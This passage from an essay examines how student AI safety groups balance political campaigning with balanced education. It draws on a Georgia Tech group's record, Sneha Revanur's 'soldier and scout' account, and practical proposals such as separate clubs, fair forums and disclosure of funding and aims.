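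The writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to do more harm than good, by promoting crude proposals and making reasonable organisations look like cranks. Damage to its reputation is a serious danger for a student group, because a new club may lack the years of published work that help a think tank recover from one embarrassing protest. But Leicht objects mainly to building a broad movement, so his argument has less force against a few students who submit a careful letter on one bill.

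### What Georgia Tech did next

There is no sign that the plan led to a campaign. In July 2026 Khire and colleagues reported on the group's fellowships, speakers, research, contact with professors and policy trip to Washington, but mentioned no campaign for a law and no workshops for politicians or community leaders. They wrote that they were still running many of their earlier activities. Some members may have campaigned on their own.

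The organisers did carry out a related part of the plan, which was to win over decision-makers inside the university, such as the dean of computing. They could meet these people on campus and did not need public opinion to change first. They also had less time than they had hoped. Students on the group's research projects said lack of time was the main reason the projects struggled, and a political campaign would have made similar demands on their time.

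The prediction about voters was partly right. Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that AI was gaining importance with voters faster than any other issue, but she did not expect it to decide many votes in that year's midterm elections. A campaign in 2025–26 might have been early, though by that autumn Congress and several states were working on major bills that informed local supporters could have helped.

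### How campaigning can erode judgement

Revanur describes the conflict as a choice between being a "soldier", who defends a position, and a "scout", who tries to find out what is true even when the answer is unwelcome. The writer Julia Galef popularised these terms. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that an AI advocate has to be both, and that getting good at one tends to make a person worse at the other.

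She explained that this happens because politics rewards people who can shape a message for each audience and hold a coalition together. Someone can become very good at this without asking whether they believe the message. Each success makes it harder to question the message, since allies depend on it and a change of mind would let them down. AI safety researchers have the opposite habit of examining even a casual remark as if it were an important claim. This catches mistakes, but in her words it "doesn't automatically make things happen in the world".

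Her own change of mind about catastrophic risk supports the warning. She credits it to stepping back and asking whether she was wrong, but it took the release of ChatGPT to make her do that. Good intentions may therefore not be enough to make campaigners question their own views, and they may need evidence that is impossible to ignore. For risks like engineered pandemics, such evidence would come too late.

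This is one person's account of her own thinking, and other advocates may find the switch easier. The difficulty matters more for students than for professionals, because someone who takes a public position at 18 may spend years defending an opinion they formed in a few weeks. Revanur says that AI safety researchers are unusually willing to talk to beginners. They are good at spotting weak arguments, but many of them share the same basic worries, so a student who wants to test those worries also needs to talk to people outside the field.

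### Ways to keep the two jobs apart

In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on lobbying by charities, noting that a group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) organisation and do its other work through a separate charity. Students could similarly run a reading group and an advocacy club with different leaders, budgets and mailing lists, so that fellows know which one they have joined. But this takes more organisers than most campuses have, and if the same few students run both clubs, people are unlikely to believe they are separate.

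Personal endorsements are easier to arrange. Chung explains that a charity's leaders may support candidates in their private lives, but not at its events or in its publications, even at their own expense. They may mention their role in the charity as long as they do not imply that it agrees with them. A campus group could apply the same rule to bills and let members sign letters under their own names. It would lose the influence of a group endorsement, but this matters little if legislators take as little notice of distant student clubs as they probably did with SB 1047.

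A group can also make its events fairer by adopting the features of an unbiased candidate forum. An independent panel writes the questions, each speaker gets an equal chance to present a case, and the moderator does not comment on the answers. Deciding who counts as the other side is hard. A debate between a supporter of yearly audits and a supporter of audits every two years would meet all these conditions but teach students little about whether audits are a good idea. For most AI safety groups, the missing speaker is someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely or expects regulation to make things worse.

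Open disclosure takes almost no effort, and every group could do it. The Harvard group is already open about its concern with catastrophic risk. A group could also say who funds it, whether it takes positions on bills and what it hopes fellows will do afterwards. The same standard would rule out a suggestion in the 2025 advice that students could get into major newspapers by ghostwriting opinion pieces for a well-known professor. Readers would not know that a student group had written the article, though ghostwriting is common in politics.

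A one-sided course is unfair even with disclosure, because beginners cannot easily supply the arguments it leaves out. Organisers could check whether a course was one-sided by asking fellows at the last meeting to write down, anonymously, the best objection to the organisers' views. If most cannot, the group has been campaigning.
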